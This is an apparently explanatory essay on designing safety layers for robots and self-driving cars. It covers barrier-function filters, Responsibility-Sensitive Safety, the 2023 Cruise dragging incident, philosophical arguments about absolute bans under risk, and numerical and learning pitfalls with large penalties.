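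A safety filter can also keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. The filter makes the smallest change it can to each command, and the resulting commands may not take the robot to its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a filter can create new resting points away from the goal, some of them stable, so that a small nudge does not free the robot. For example, if a patient stands exactly between the robot and its destination, the planner keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps reducing the speed to zero, so the robot blocks the corridor until someone moves.

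The function h in this example measures distance, so a designer who uses it has replaced the ban on killing with a ban on coming close. In the corridor, the filter would allow WAIT and might rule out both ways of passing, even though passing slowly causes half as many injuries as waiting. A smaller margin combined with a speed limit could rule out PASS FAST and leave the other two plans to the cost function, which would choose PASS SLOWLY. But a designer needs to compare the plans' risks to know that these limits are the right ones.

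### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars can't keep half a metre from everyone at all times, since other drivers may hit them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set a different aim for the driving software of Mobileye, their employer: the car should never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into rules that a computer can check. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

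d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits:

1. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max and stops after v_f² / (2 × b_max) metres.
2. During its response time ρ, the rear car is still accelerating at a, which gives the first two terms.
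3. The rear car then brakes at no less than b_min, which gives the third term.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The response time is 0.8 seconds, the value that *SafeCast* (2025) uses for highways, and the rear car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5. If the front car brakes at no more than 8, the safe distance is

24 + 0.6 + 99.9 − 56.3 ≈ 68 metres

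When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake as in the third step until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the distance rules. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both along the road and sideways, so a car in the next lane does not trigger the rule.

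A proof of this kind can save an impractical amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want self-driving cars to have one per billion. A company would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles to demonstrate this rate, and start again after every change to the planning software. With a proof, the company can change the planner freely as long as it still follows the rules.

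However, the proof covers only what the car perceives. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss the car in front, nothing guarantees the first rule. The proof also depends on b_max, and this value involves the same kind of trade-off as a cost function:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
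| 8 m/s² | 68 m |
| 10 m/s² | 79 m |
| No limit | 124 m |

With no limit on how hard vehicles ahead are assumed to brake, the car has to treat each of them as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally. A designer who sets the limit at 8 accepts some risk that a car ahead will brake harder, in return for shorter gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade soundness for usefulness, and want regulators to set them. The IEEE working group (*WG*) describes a 2022 standard that defines the minimum assumptions such models must make about other road users.

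RSS also does not aim for the least harm. Its fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, so the car may not cause a minor collision to prevent a fatal one. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues similarly kept their car in its lane when swerving would have led to a milder crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign blame wrongly when a driver helps someone by departing from the prescribed response.

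### When the fallback does the damage

When a safety layer overrides the planner, it needs a safe fallback, which for most factory robots is to stop. Stopping doesn't work for a robot that stays upright only by constantly balancing, because it may fall on someone when its motors lose power. IEEE (2025) reports that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when still. A standard for industrial robots that balance actively, including humanoids, is still a committee draft at ISO. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years.

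A car can stop without falling over, but a manoeuvre meant to make things safer can still cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco injured a pedestrian by carrying out such a manoeuvre. The operator, Cruise, commissioned an investigation and published the analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). According to that analysis, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked a quarter of a second before impact, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

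A collision-detection system then determined what the taxi did next. It ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone, and selected an emergency stop for the more severe ones and a pullover to the outermost lane for others. Just before impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors used to locate her. The system located her at the side of the car, recorded a side impact and selected the pullover. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the system from recognizing this. The taxi started moving 1.83 seconds after the impact and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because the resistance of her body made a wheel spin at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

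Engineers call the state that such a manoeuvre is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the term overstates the safety of this state, since it only means a stable stop, which need not minimise risk. Koopman recommends that a car establish where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves again. In this case, the car could have waited for the remote assistants, who connected within five seconds but found it already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, a safety mechanism included a trade-off between delay and injury.

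Strict limits on component failures would not have prevented the dragging, because Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to it. The system worked as designed, but on wrong information about where the pedestrian was. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is once every 300,000 to 3 million hours, or hundreds to thousands of times as often as the one fatality per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for. Many serious injuries, however, are not fatal. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi where it was.

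Staying put is not always right either. Cruise's rules for malfunctions required a car with partly working software to steer out of high-risk areas such as intersections, and one that had lost its main driving software to stop in its lane. A car stopped on a railway crossing should move if nobody is underneath it. The designer has to rank the fallbacks for each situation, and the layer can apply that ranking correctly only if it identifies the situation correctly.

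### When two limits conflict

The layer also needs a ranking when no command satisfies all its limits. Suppose the hospital robot is between two people. A patient walks towards it from the front at 0.8 metres per second, and a visitor stands behind it. The robot is 0.2 metres outside the patient's safety margin and 0.3 metres outside the visitor's. With the same α as before and u as the forward speed, the two constraints are

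patient: u ≤ 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

visitor: u ≥ −0.3

The robot has to reverse at 0.6 metres per second or more to satisfy the first constraint and at 0.3 or less to satisfy the second, so the quadratic program has no solution.

One remedy is to make both constraints soft. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) combines several barrier functions with slack variables for such purposes. In the example, the designer adds slacks s₁ and s₂ for the patient and the visitor:

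u ≤ −0.6 + s₁ and u ≥ −0.3 − s₂

The slacks must add up to at least 0.3. If the layer's penalty is M₁ × s₁ + M₂ × s₂, with both weights large enough to outweigh the planner's command, the whole violation falls on the person with the smaller weight. With M₁ larger than M₂, the robot reverses at 0.6 metres per second and the visitor has to step aside. If the penalty uses the squares of the slacks with equal weights, the robot reverses at 0.45 metres per second and violates both limits equally. A preemptive solver would not need weights, but the designer would still have to specify whose limit comes first.

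RSS avoids many such conflicts by giving each duty to one party. The robot car has an upper limit on its acceleration for each nearby car, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Their rules make the driver behind responsible for avoiding that collision, as traffic law usually does. No such law determines whether the robot in the corridor owes more room to the patient or to the visitor, so the safety layer's designer has to decide.

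## Whether an absolute ban survives unavoidable risk

Even under an absolute ban on killing, the designer of a safety layer has to decide which risks count. People usually state such bans for acts that certainly kill, but almost everything a robot does near a frail patient carries only a risk of killing. Philosophers have argued about how to extend a ban to risky acts, and whether the extended ban is still absolute.

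### The swamping argument

The swamping argument against a strict ranking is that two plans practically never tie on the probability of death, p:

1. The robot looks at the graded cost G of two plans only if their values of p are exactly equal.
2. The probability of death depends continuously on speed, distance, the patient's balance and much else, so p can take any value in some range.
3. If two such values vary freely, the probability that they are exactly equal is zero.
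4. The robot therefore chooses by p alone, and the designer could delete injury, distress and delay from the cost function without changing what it does.

The argument is valid, but step 3 fails when plans have the same risk for a structural reason, as many routes did in Shan and Englot's tests. It also fails in a ward the robot knows is empty, where the robot can give every route a risk of zero and choose by delay. Step 3 holds when someone is close enough to get hurt, which is when the lower levels are supposed to matter.

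The argument becomes sharper if the robot can adjust a plan by small amounts. Suppose it passes a patient who is holding a handrail. If it passes too close, it may hit the patient, and if it keeps too far away, it blocks the rail on the other side. At some distance x₀ the risk of death is lowest, and near that point the risk curve is flat, while distress keeps falling as the robot moves away:

p(x) ≈ p₀ + a × (x − x₀)²

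G(x) ≈ G₀ − b × (x − x₀)

With a = 10⁻⁹ per square metre and b = 5 points per metre, moving slightly further out has these effects:

| Distance beyond x₀ | Added probability of death | Distress avoided (points) | Points avoided per additional death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 cm | 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 mm | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.005 | 5 × 10¹² |

The last column grows without limit as the move shrinks. Anyone who assigns a finite penalty to a death, however large, would make at least one such move, but a robot with a strict ranking refuses all of them.

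A defender of the ranking can accept this and say that the robot should simply minimise the risk of death, which follows from the Safety First axiom and Independence together. But the defender can then no longer claim that the lower levels make the robot considerate.

### Errors larger than the differences

The ranking is meant to compare true probabilities of death, but a robot has only estimates. Nobody could observe the difference between WAIT and PASS SLOWLY in practice, so the designer would have to calculate it from models of how people fall and how robots brake. Suppose each plan's estimate is off by an independent random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The table shows how often the estimates would rank two plans correctly. The typical error is one standard deviation.

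| Typical error of each estimate | WAIT safer than PASS SLOWLY | PASS SLOWLY safer than PASS FAST |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 76% | over 99.9% |
| A factor of 2 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| A factor of 10 | 51% | 88% |

An estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk would be remarkably accurate if it were off by only a factor of 2. Even then, the choice between waiting and passing slowly would be little better than random, yet the ranking gives it priority over nine points of distress and a halving of the risk of injury.

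In reality, some errors affect the estimates for both plans. If the model underestimates how easily the patient's bones break, both estimates may be too low by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Other errors affect only one plan, such as a wrong guess about whether the patient will lean on the stationary robot to get around it.

A robot that always takes the plan with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk it has badly underestimated, and comparing more plans makes the underestimate worse. Nav2's controller generates 1,000 trajectories at a time. If 1,000 plans had the same true risk, and each estimate had an independent error of a factor of 2, the lowest estimate would typically be about a ninth of the true risk.

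Errors in estimated probabilities affect every method that uses them, but a finite penalty limits their effect. If the penalty for a death is ten billion points, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the probability of death changes a plan's total cost by one point, so it can reverse a choice only between plans whose totals are within a point of each other. Under a strict ranking of deaths above injuries, the same error can reverse a choice between plans that differ by any number of injuries.

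### Acts that are allowed only one at a time

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how someone who absolutely forbids a kind of act should treat an act that may or may not be of that kind. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, summarise the central example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. It is uncertain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If the ban covers killing people who mean no harm, the shot may or may not violate it.

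Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, sets out the three rules that Jackson and Smith considered:

- Forbid every act that has any probability of violating the ban.
- Forbid only acts that are certain to violate it.
- Forbid acts whose probability of violating it is t or higher.

The first rule is a cap of zero, which forbids all three plans in the corridor. The second allows all three plans and almost anything else a robot might do, since hardly any act is certain to kill. The third is a risk cap.

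Jackson and Smith reject the third rule because, under it, two acts can each be allowed while doing both is forbidden. The same problem can arise in the corridor. Suppose the cap is 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the robot will meet two patients in turn. Passing slowly has a death probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so it is allowed with either patient, and it has a much lower graded cost than waiting. But if the robot plans both encounters together, passing slowly twice has a death probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the cap. Passing slowly once and waiting once is also over the cap, so the robot has to wait both times, although nothing about either patient has changed. Jackson and Smith call such a conflict an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma".

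Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every view on which one consideration outweighs any quantity of another, which includes strict rankings. The argument relies on a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where one act affects whether the other is appropriate. For example, someone defusing a bomb may be able to cut either the red wire or the blue wire safely, but cutting both sets it off, so cutting the red wire is not appropriate if you also cut the blue one. The robot's two encounters don't interact in this way, so the principle applies to them.

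An absolutist could deny that the two encounters are morally independent and apply the cap to whole sequences of acts. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish someone whose probability of innocence is above t, and a court convicts only when that probability is below a thousandth of t. If t is 5 percent, the court is at least 99.995 percent sure of every conviction. Over a million convictions near that limit, it would punish about 50 innocent people, so it could not operate under a cap on the whole sequence. A separate cap for each decision-maker is no better. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95 percent.

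Aboodi, Borer and Enoch deny a different premise. They argue that the ban protects the rights of individuals, and that a group of patients has no separate right. In the example with two patients, neither faces a risk above 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the robot may pass both slowly. This reply works when the patients are different people and the duty is owed to each individually. Lee-Stronach points out that it fails if the duty is to avoid killing anyone, whoever that turns out to be, because the combined risk then counts. Huemer adds that it also fails when two acts endanger the same person, as happens to any hospital patient who stays for more than a day.

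In a more damaging example from Huemer, a soldier in a just war can end it in two ways, either of which would save far more lives than it would take. The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, along with the million civilians inside. If the limit on each person's risk is 10 percent, the rule forbids the first option and allows the second. A rule that protects individuals must also limit the number of people who die.

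Absolutists can also restrict the ban to intended killing, as an absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect does, and say that people usually know their own intentions. Huemer doubts that this helps in war or in court, where people intentionally harm someone who may or may not be innocent. The restricted ban wouldn't help the designer of a delivery robot, who is worried about accidents. None of the three plans in the corridor aims at the patient's death, so the ban would allow all three.

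### What the defenders give up

Lee-Stronach accepts that Jackson and Smith are right about option absolutism, which forbids some acts whatever the alternatives, and proves an impossibility result for it. But Lee-Stronach argues that few absolutists, if any, hold this view. Most or all of them can instead be read as relational absolutists, who forbid an act because of how it compares with the other acts available, and this view can avoid the problem. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* gives further possibility and impossibility results for theories with moral constraints.

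A cap is a form of option absolutism, because it can forbid every plan at once. A strict ranking is relational: it rejects a plan only when another has a lower probability of death, so it always leaves the robot a permitted plan. The ranking also satisfies Huemer's principle in the example with two patients, because waiting has the lower risk with each patient and waiting twice has the lowest total risk. The puzzle about pairs of acts is therefore an objection to caps but not to a strict ranking. The other half of Huemer's argument still applies to the ranking, namely that it is absurdly restrictive to give priority to avoiding every extra bit of risk.

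To make the ranking less restrictive, Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some small threshold. The defence is that people have limited time and attention, so they may do better, even by the ranking's own standard, if they ignore very small probabilities. Lee-Stronach concedes that this defence may not cover more capable agents. It is unclear whether it covers robots, which can easily multiply by 10⁻¹⁰ but cannot estimate such a small probability accurately.

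Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, turns the idea into a precise rule:

1. List the possible outcomes of every act and discard those whose probability is below a threshold.
2. Recalculate the probabilities of the remaining outcomes as if the discarded ones could not happen.
3. Work out the expected value on each priority level and rank the acts in lexicographic order.

In Smith's example, a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. If the threshold is twice that, the risk of death is ignored and the drive ranks above leaving the friend in pain. Smith does not say that one has to drive, and acting on the full probabilities may also be allowed. With the same threshold in the corridor, the robot may pass slowly but not fast, because passing fast has a death probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is too high to ignore.

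Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists "partition sensitivity" as one of the problems with ignoring improbable outcomes. The result can depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. A designer could split death from passing fast into death from a head injury, a broken hip or a heart attack. If the three are equally likely, each has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is below Smith's threshold. The robot would then discard all three and pass fast, as if the patient could not die. To prevent this, the designer has to fix the list of outcomes in advance and keep death as a single item.

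Smith also proposes that people should ignore outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. This might explain why a driver can disregard a freak accident. It is less helpful for a frail patient, for whom a fatal fall may be a normal event. A robot would also need a way to measure abnormality.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory, without giving up the continuity axiom. They deny that each additional headache is as bad as the one before. If the total badness of headaches levels off below the badness of a death, no number of headaches outweighs a certain death, but a headache can still outweigh a small risk of death. In an example from Lee-Stronach's thesis, a donation to one charity has a 1 percent chance of saving a life, which is worth 10, and a donation to another is certain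 to cure many headaches, which is worth about 5. The expected values are 0.1 and about 5, so the donor should cure the headaches.

For a robot, suppose that one fright counts for 1, that any number of frights together count for less than B, and that a death counts for D, which is at least B. The robot will then accept

a death probability of up to 1/D to prevent one fright

a death probability of less than B/D to prevent any number of frights

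With D at a billion and B at a million, these limits are one in a billion and one in a thousand. The same formula gives the designer a finite weight for a single fright and an upper limit on risk, which is attractive. But it still trades deaths against frights, and only makes each additional fright count for less.

To apply the discount, one must decide which benefits are counted together in one bulk. Lee-Stronach imagines that the donor receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, curing more is worth only about 0.001 and the money should go to saving a life, but if they don't count, it should go to headaches again. Restarting the count for every donation also has the odd result that paying in instalments does more good than paying the same sum at once. Freire and Delgado's criterion for robots levels off in the same way, so it is also unclear whether patients met earlier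 in a shift should count. Martin Smith objects that the approach places different values on different people's wellbeing, since the last person frightened counts for almost nothing.

Huemer would give up lexical priority instead. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has the weight p × W. This is a finite penalty, and it treats pairs of acts consistently, whether they are judged separately or together, because the weights add up.

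### Slack and its cycles

The philosopher Stefánsson argues that models of the precautionary principle that use ranked utilities must either permit choice cycles, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest difference in value possible in the context. A robot that refuses all three plans is paralysed, and one that waits because of a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ illustrates the third problem.

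Hausner's theorem helps to explain why the trilemma is hard to escape. Preferences that are complete, transitive and independent can be represented by a list of expected values, compared in order. If the first value counts only deaths, tiny differences in the risk of death decide almost every choice. If it also counts something else, a finite amount of that other thing can outweigh a death. A designer who wants to avoid both results has to give up one of the three axioms. A threshold on risk violates independence, and slack, the usual engineering remedy, violates transitivity.

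Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced slack into ranked MDPs because a strict ranking can be "too rigid". In terms of costs, their method keeps every action a that satisfies

Q₁(s, a) ≤ min Q₁(s, ·) + η

and chooses among these by the next cost. Q₁(s, a) is the expected top-level cost of taking action a in state s and following the plan from there. The designer chooses a total slack δ, and the method allows η = (1 − γ) × δ at each step, where γ is the discount factor. In the worst case, the robot uses all of its slack at every step and loses

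η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ

so the total stays within the limit.

Wray and colleagues tried the method on road maps of ten US cities, with a car that could drive itself only on larger roads. When the driver was alert, travel time ranked first, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where the car could take over. When the driver was tired, the effort of manual driving ranked first. In an example from Boston, the planner sent alert drivers along direct routes and tired drivers along longer ones on which the car could drive itself. This is sensible, but allowing a few seconds of slack in travel time is much easier to accept than allowing slack in the probability of death.

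The formula for η also causes a problem when the top cost is death. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the robot may use a hundredth of the total slack at each step. If the designer does not discount deaths, γ is 1 and η is zero, so the ranking becomes strict again. To keep any slack, the designer would have to divide it among a fixed number of steps.

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein re-examined the approach later in 2015, in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*. They showed that such problems can also be solved as constrained MDPs, with strong guarantees. The original algorithm performed well in practice but did not always offer the same guarantees. Treating slack as a constraint turns it into a relative risk cap like Lesser and Abate's.

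Both versions measure slack from the best available plan, so the choice depends on which plans are available. Suppose three plans have the following risks and costs, and the slack on risk is 1.5:

| Plan | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 30 |
| Y | 2 | 20 |
| Z | 3 | 10 |

| Available plans | Lowest risk | Plans within the slack | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | X, Y | Y |
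| Y and Z | 2 | Y, Z | Z |
| X and Z | 1 | X | X |
| X, Y and Z | 1 | X, Y | Y |

Choosing between two options at a time, the robot prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, so its preferences are cyclic. Offered all three, it picks Y, but if X is removed it picks Z, even though it was not going to choose X.

People do this too. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell, from 7 in 24 for $5.00 to 11 in 24 for $4.00. Some participants ignored the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but preferred the better chance when they compared the two ends of the series. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder, a strict ranking of criteria in which small differences on the first criterion are ignored.

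The circle does no harm if a robot chooses once from a fixed set of plans, because the robot always finds a plan and its risk never exceeds the lowest available by more than the slack. But most robots replan several times a second, and their options change as they move. A robot that starts with X and Y available chooses Y. A moment later, X may be out of reach and Z may have become possible, so the robot switches to Z. Its risk is now two units above that of X, although the slack was 1.5. With enough replanning, the risk could keep rising even though each increase is within the slack. The designer can prevent this by measuring slack from the lowest risk available at the start of the encounter, which would rule out Z.

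### Background risk and estimates that look alike

A fixed risk threshold removes the circle. Wongpiromsarn's method counts only risk above the threshold. With a threshold of 2, X and Y have no excess risk and Z has an excess of 1, so the order is Y, X, Z regardless of which plans are available.

One way to justify a threshold is to compare it with the risks people already live with. A patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year has a risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per second. The difference in risk between waiting and passing slowly, 10⁻¹⁰, equals about 0.03 seconds of that background risk, and the whole risk of passing fast equals about 16 seconds. It seems reasonable for a robot to disregard the 0.03-second difference, but the robot's risk is still added to the risk from the patient's illness. A threshold based on each patient's own background risk would also let the robot take the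 most risks with the people closest to death, so the threshold should be the same for everyone.

Background risk does not answer Jackson and Smith's objection, because a robot can still be below the threshold in each of two encounters when it plans them separately, but above it when it plans them together. Swamping also returns once every plan is above the threshold. Suppose a patient is falling and the robot has two options, with death probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0010001. It must take the first even if doing so is certain to break a visitor's arm. A designer can avoid this by giving the risk of death a finite weight above the threshold, or by grouping risks there into broad classes, but then the ranking is no longer strict where the danger is greatest.

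A designer can instead treat plans as tied when the robot's estimates cannot tell them apart, so that the robot does not frighten a patient over a difference nobody can detect. This is still a form of slack, with the tolerance set by the size of the estimation error instead of chosen by the designer. It can produce the same cycle of preferences, because X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, while X and Z are clearly different.

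The rule also lets a robot take greater risks when its sensors are worse. Suppose two plans tie unless their estimates differ by at least two standard deviations of the error in the comparison. With independent errors of a factor of 2, risks within a factor of about 7 tie, so the robot passes slowly. With errors of a factor of 10, risks within a factor of about 670 tie. Passing fast is 50 times as dangerous as waiting, so all three plans tie and the robot rushes past the patient.

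The designer can instead have the robot treat two plans as equally safe only when it can show that the difference in risk is below an acceptable level. The designer must also choose and defend that level, but under this rule poor sensors make the robot more careful. If its risk estimates could be off by a factor of 10, the robot could not rule out that passing fast kills one patient in 200,000, so it would slow down.

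## Whether arithmetic and learning preserve the ranking

A robot with perfect sensors may still fail to follow its designer's ranking. Its computer rounds numbers, and if it learns its policy by trial and error, it has to learn about deaths from runs in which deaths are rare.

### Rounding in large penalties

Computers usually store costs as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and the 64-bit format keeps 53, or about sixteen. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size:

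| Size of the number | Gap in the 32-bit format | Gap in the 64-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.06 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁹ | 64 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.6 billion | 16 |

Suppose a death has a penalty of a billion points, and a falling patient will die whatever the robot does. One plan also causes a visitor 5 points of distress, while another causes 1 point. In the 32-bit format, both plans have a total penalty of exactly 1,000,000,000, so the robot cannot pick the kinder one. The 64-bit format preserves the difference, but loses it again if a designer raises the penalty for death to 10¹⁷. Larger amounts can disappear from a running total. If a simulated shift includes one death and the computer then adds 5 points of distress at a time to a 32-bit total, the total is still a billion after a million additions.

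A robot that works with expected costs mostly avoids this problem, because it multiplies the penalty by a small probability before adding it. Even a penalty of 10¹¹ adds only 100 points to WAIT. The risk is greater for planners that add the full penalty to the cost of individual trajectories. Nav2's controller does this, but its collision penalty of 1,000,000 leaves a gap of only 0.06 between representable numbers. Some neural networks use a 16-bit format whose largest finite number is 65,504, so a penalty of a billion becomes infinity.

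Floating-point arithmetic includes a value for infinity, but infinity times zero is "not a number". The formula G + ∞ × p therefore gives an undefined cost to exactly the plans that have no risk of death. Testing whether an undefined cost is lower than another always returns false, so a planner may skip the only safe plan. The program has to check for zero risk before it multiplies.

A strict ranking needs no large numbers if the computer stores each level separately, but the designer still has to choose which probability to store. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the robot stores the patient's probability of survival, WAIT and PASS SLOWLY both round to exactly 1, so the robot passes slowly. If it stores the probability of death, the two plans stay distinct, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero.

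Rounding can also separate plans that should tie. Suppose two routes pass the same three hazards in opposite orders, with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a million. In 64-bit arithmetic, the first route's total is 0.6000000000000001 and the second's is 0.6. A strict ranking then always takes the second route, however much distress it causes. A very small tolerance prevents this.

### Learning about rare deaths

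Learning causes a much larger problem than rounding. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, described it for cars that learn by policy gradient. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the average reward fastest. The car estimates this direction by trying out actions and making those that led to a high total reward more likely. The argument has three steps:

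1. A run that ends in an accident has a reward of −r, and this happens with probability p. Any other run has a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes.
2. Accidents change the average reward by −p × r. If this is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that overtakes more often can have the higher average. The penalty r therefore has to be at least about 1/p.
3. The variance of the reward is at least p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)², which is roughly p × r². With r = 1/p, that is about 1/p.

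If p is 10⁻⁹, both the penalty and the variance are about a billion. The standard deviation is then about 32,000, while the rewards for good and bad overtaking differ by at most 2. To estimate the average to within 0.1, the car would need about 100 billion runs. A run in their main example lasts 25 seconds, so this would take 79,000 years of driving.

With only a million runs, the car has a 99.9 percent chance of having no accident, in which case it estimates the average accident penalty per run at zero. If it has one accident, the estimate is 1,000 points, a thousand times the true figure. Subtracting a baseline from every reward is a standard way to reduce noise in gradients, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only moves the noise into the baseline, which the car also has to estimate.

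They concluded that the ban belongs outside the learned part. In their design, the car learns "Desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A planner that does not learn then finds the best trajectory for these Desires under hard safety constraints. They presented a demonstration in a simulated merge where cars from both sides have to cross over, but the software was proprietary and they did not compare the design with other methods. A year later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined such constraints precisely in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

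Later researchers have mostly worked around the problem. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising an earlier event, which also helps here if that event is more common. The robots of Thomas and colleagues simulate the next few steps, so they can meet some failures in simulation first. Another option is to make fatal runs more common in simulation and correct for it afterwards. If they happen with probability q instead of p, and the designer multiplies their penalty by p/q, the average stays the same and the variance from deaths falls to about

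(p × r)² / q

With p × r = 1 and q = 0.1, that is 10 instead of a billion. But the designer has to know how much rarer the fatal runs are in reality. If that ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, the weight given to a death is wrong by the same factor.

A strict ranking doesn't remove the need for data either. If the robot records each death as 1 on a separate level, the variance falls to about p, but so does the number it has to estimate, so it needs as many runs as before. The ranking does keep the noise from rare deaths out of the other levels. A robot with separate levels can learn about distress from ordinary encounters, whereas a robot with one large penalty has to detect a difference of a few points of distress in totals that occasionally jump by a billion.

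### The crash rates that published rewards accept

Researchers who train cars by trial and error have often chosen penalties far too low for the real world. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details, and for nine they could calculate the total reward for three imaginary trips: one in which the car stays parked, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it arrives.

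Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. One of these, which came with the driving simulator CARLA, gives one point for each metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none. Another was written for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

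For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured staying parked. This uses the continuity axiom, which implies that some probability of success q makes driving exactly as good as parking:

R(parked) = q × R(arrives) + (1 − q) × R(crashes)

Suppose parking is worth −5, arriving 10 and crashing −10. Driving and parking then have equal expected value when q, the probability of arriving, is 0.25, so that three trips in four end in a crash. If a full trip is one kilometre long, the car covers 0.83 kilometres per crash at that probability. If the reward function ranked avoiding crashes strictly above everything else, driving would not be worthwhile at any q below 1.

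Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk driver's risk at 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age, so the car could crash about 74,000 times as often as the sober teenager. The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, but unreported collisions are very unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

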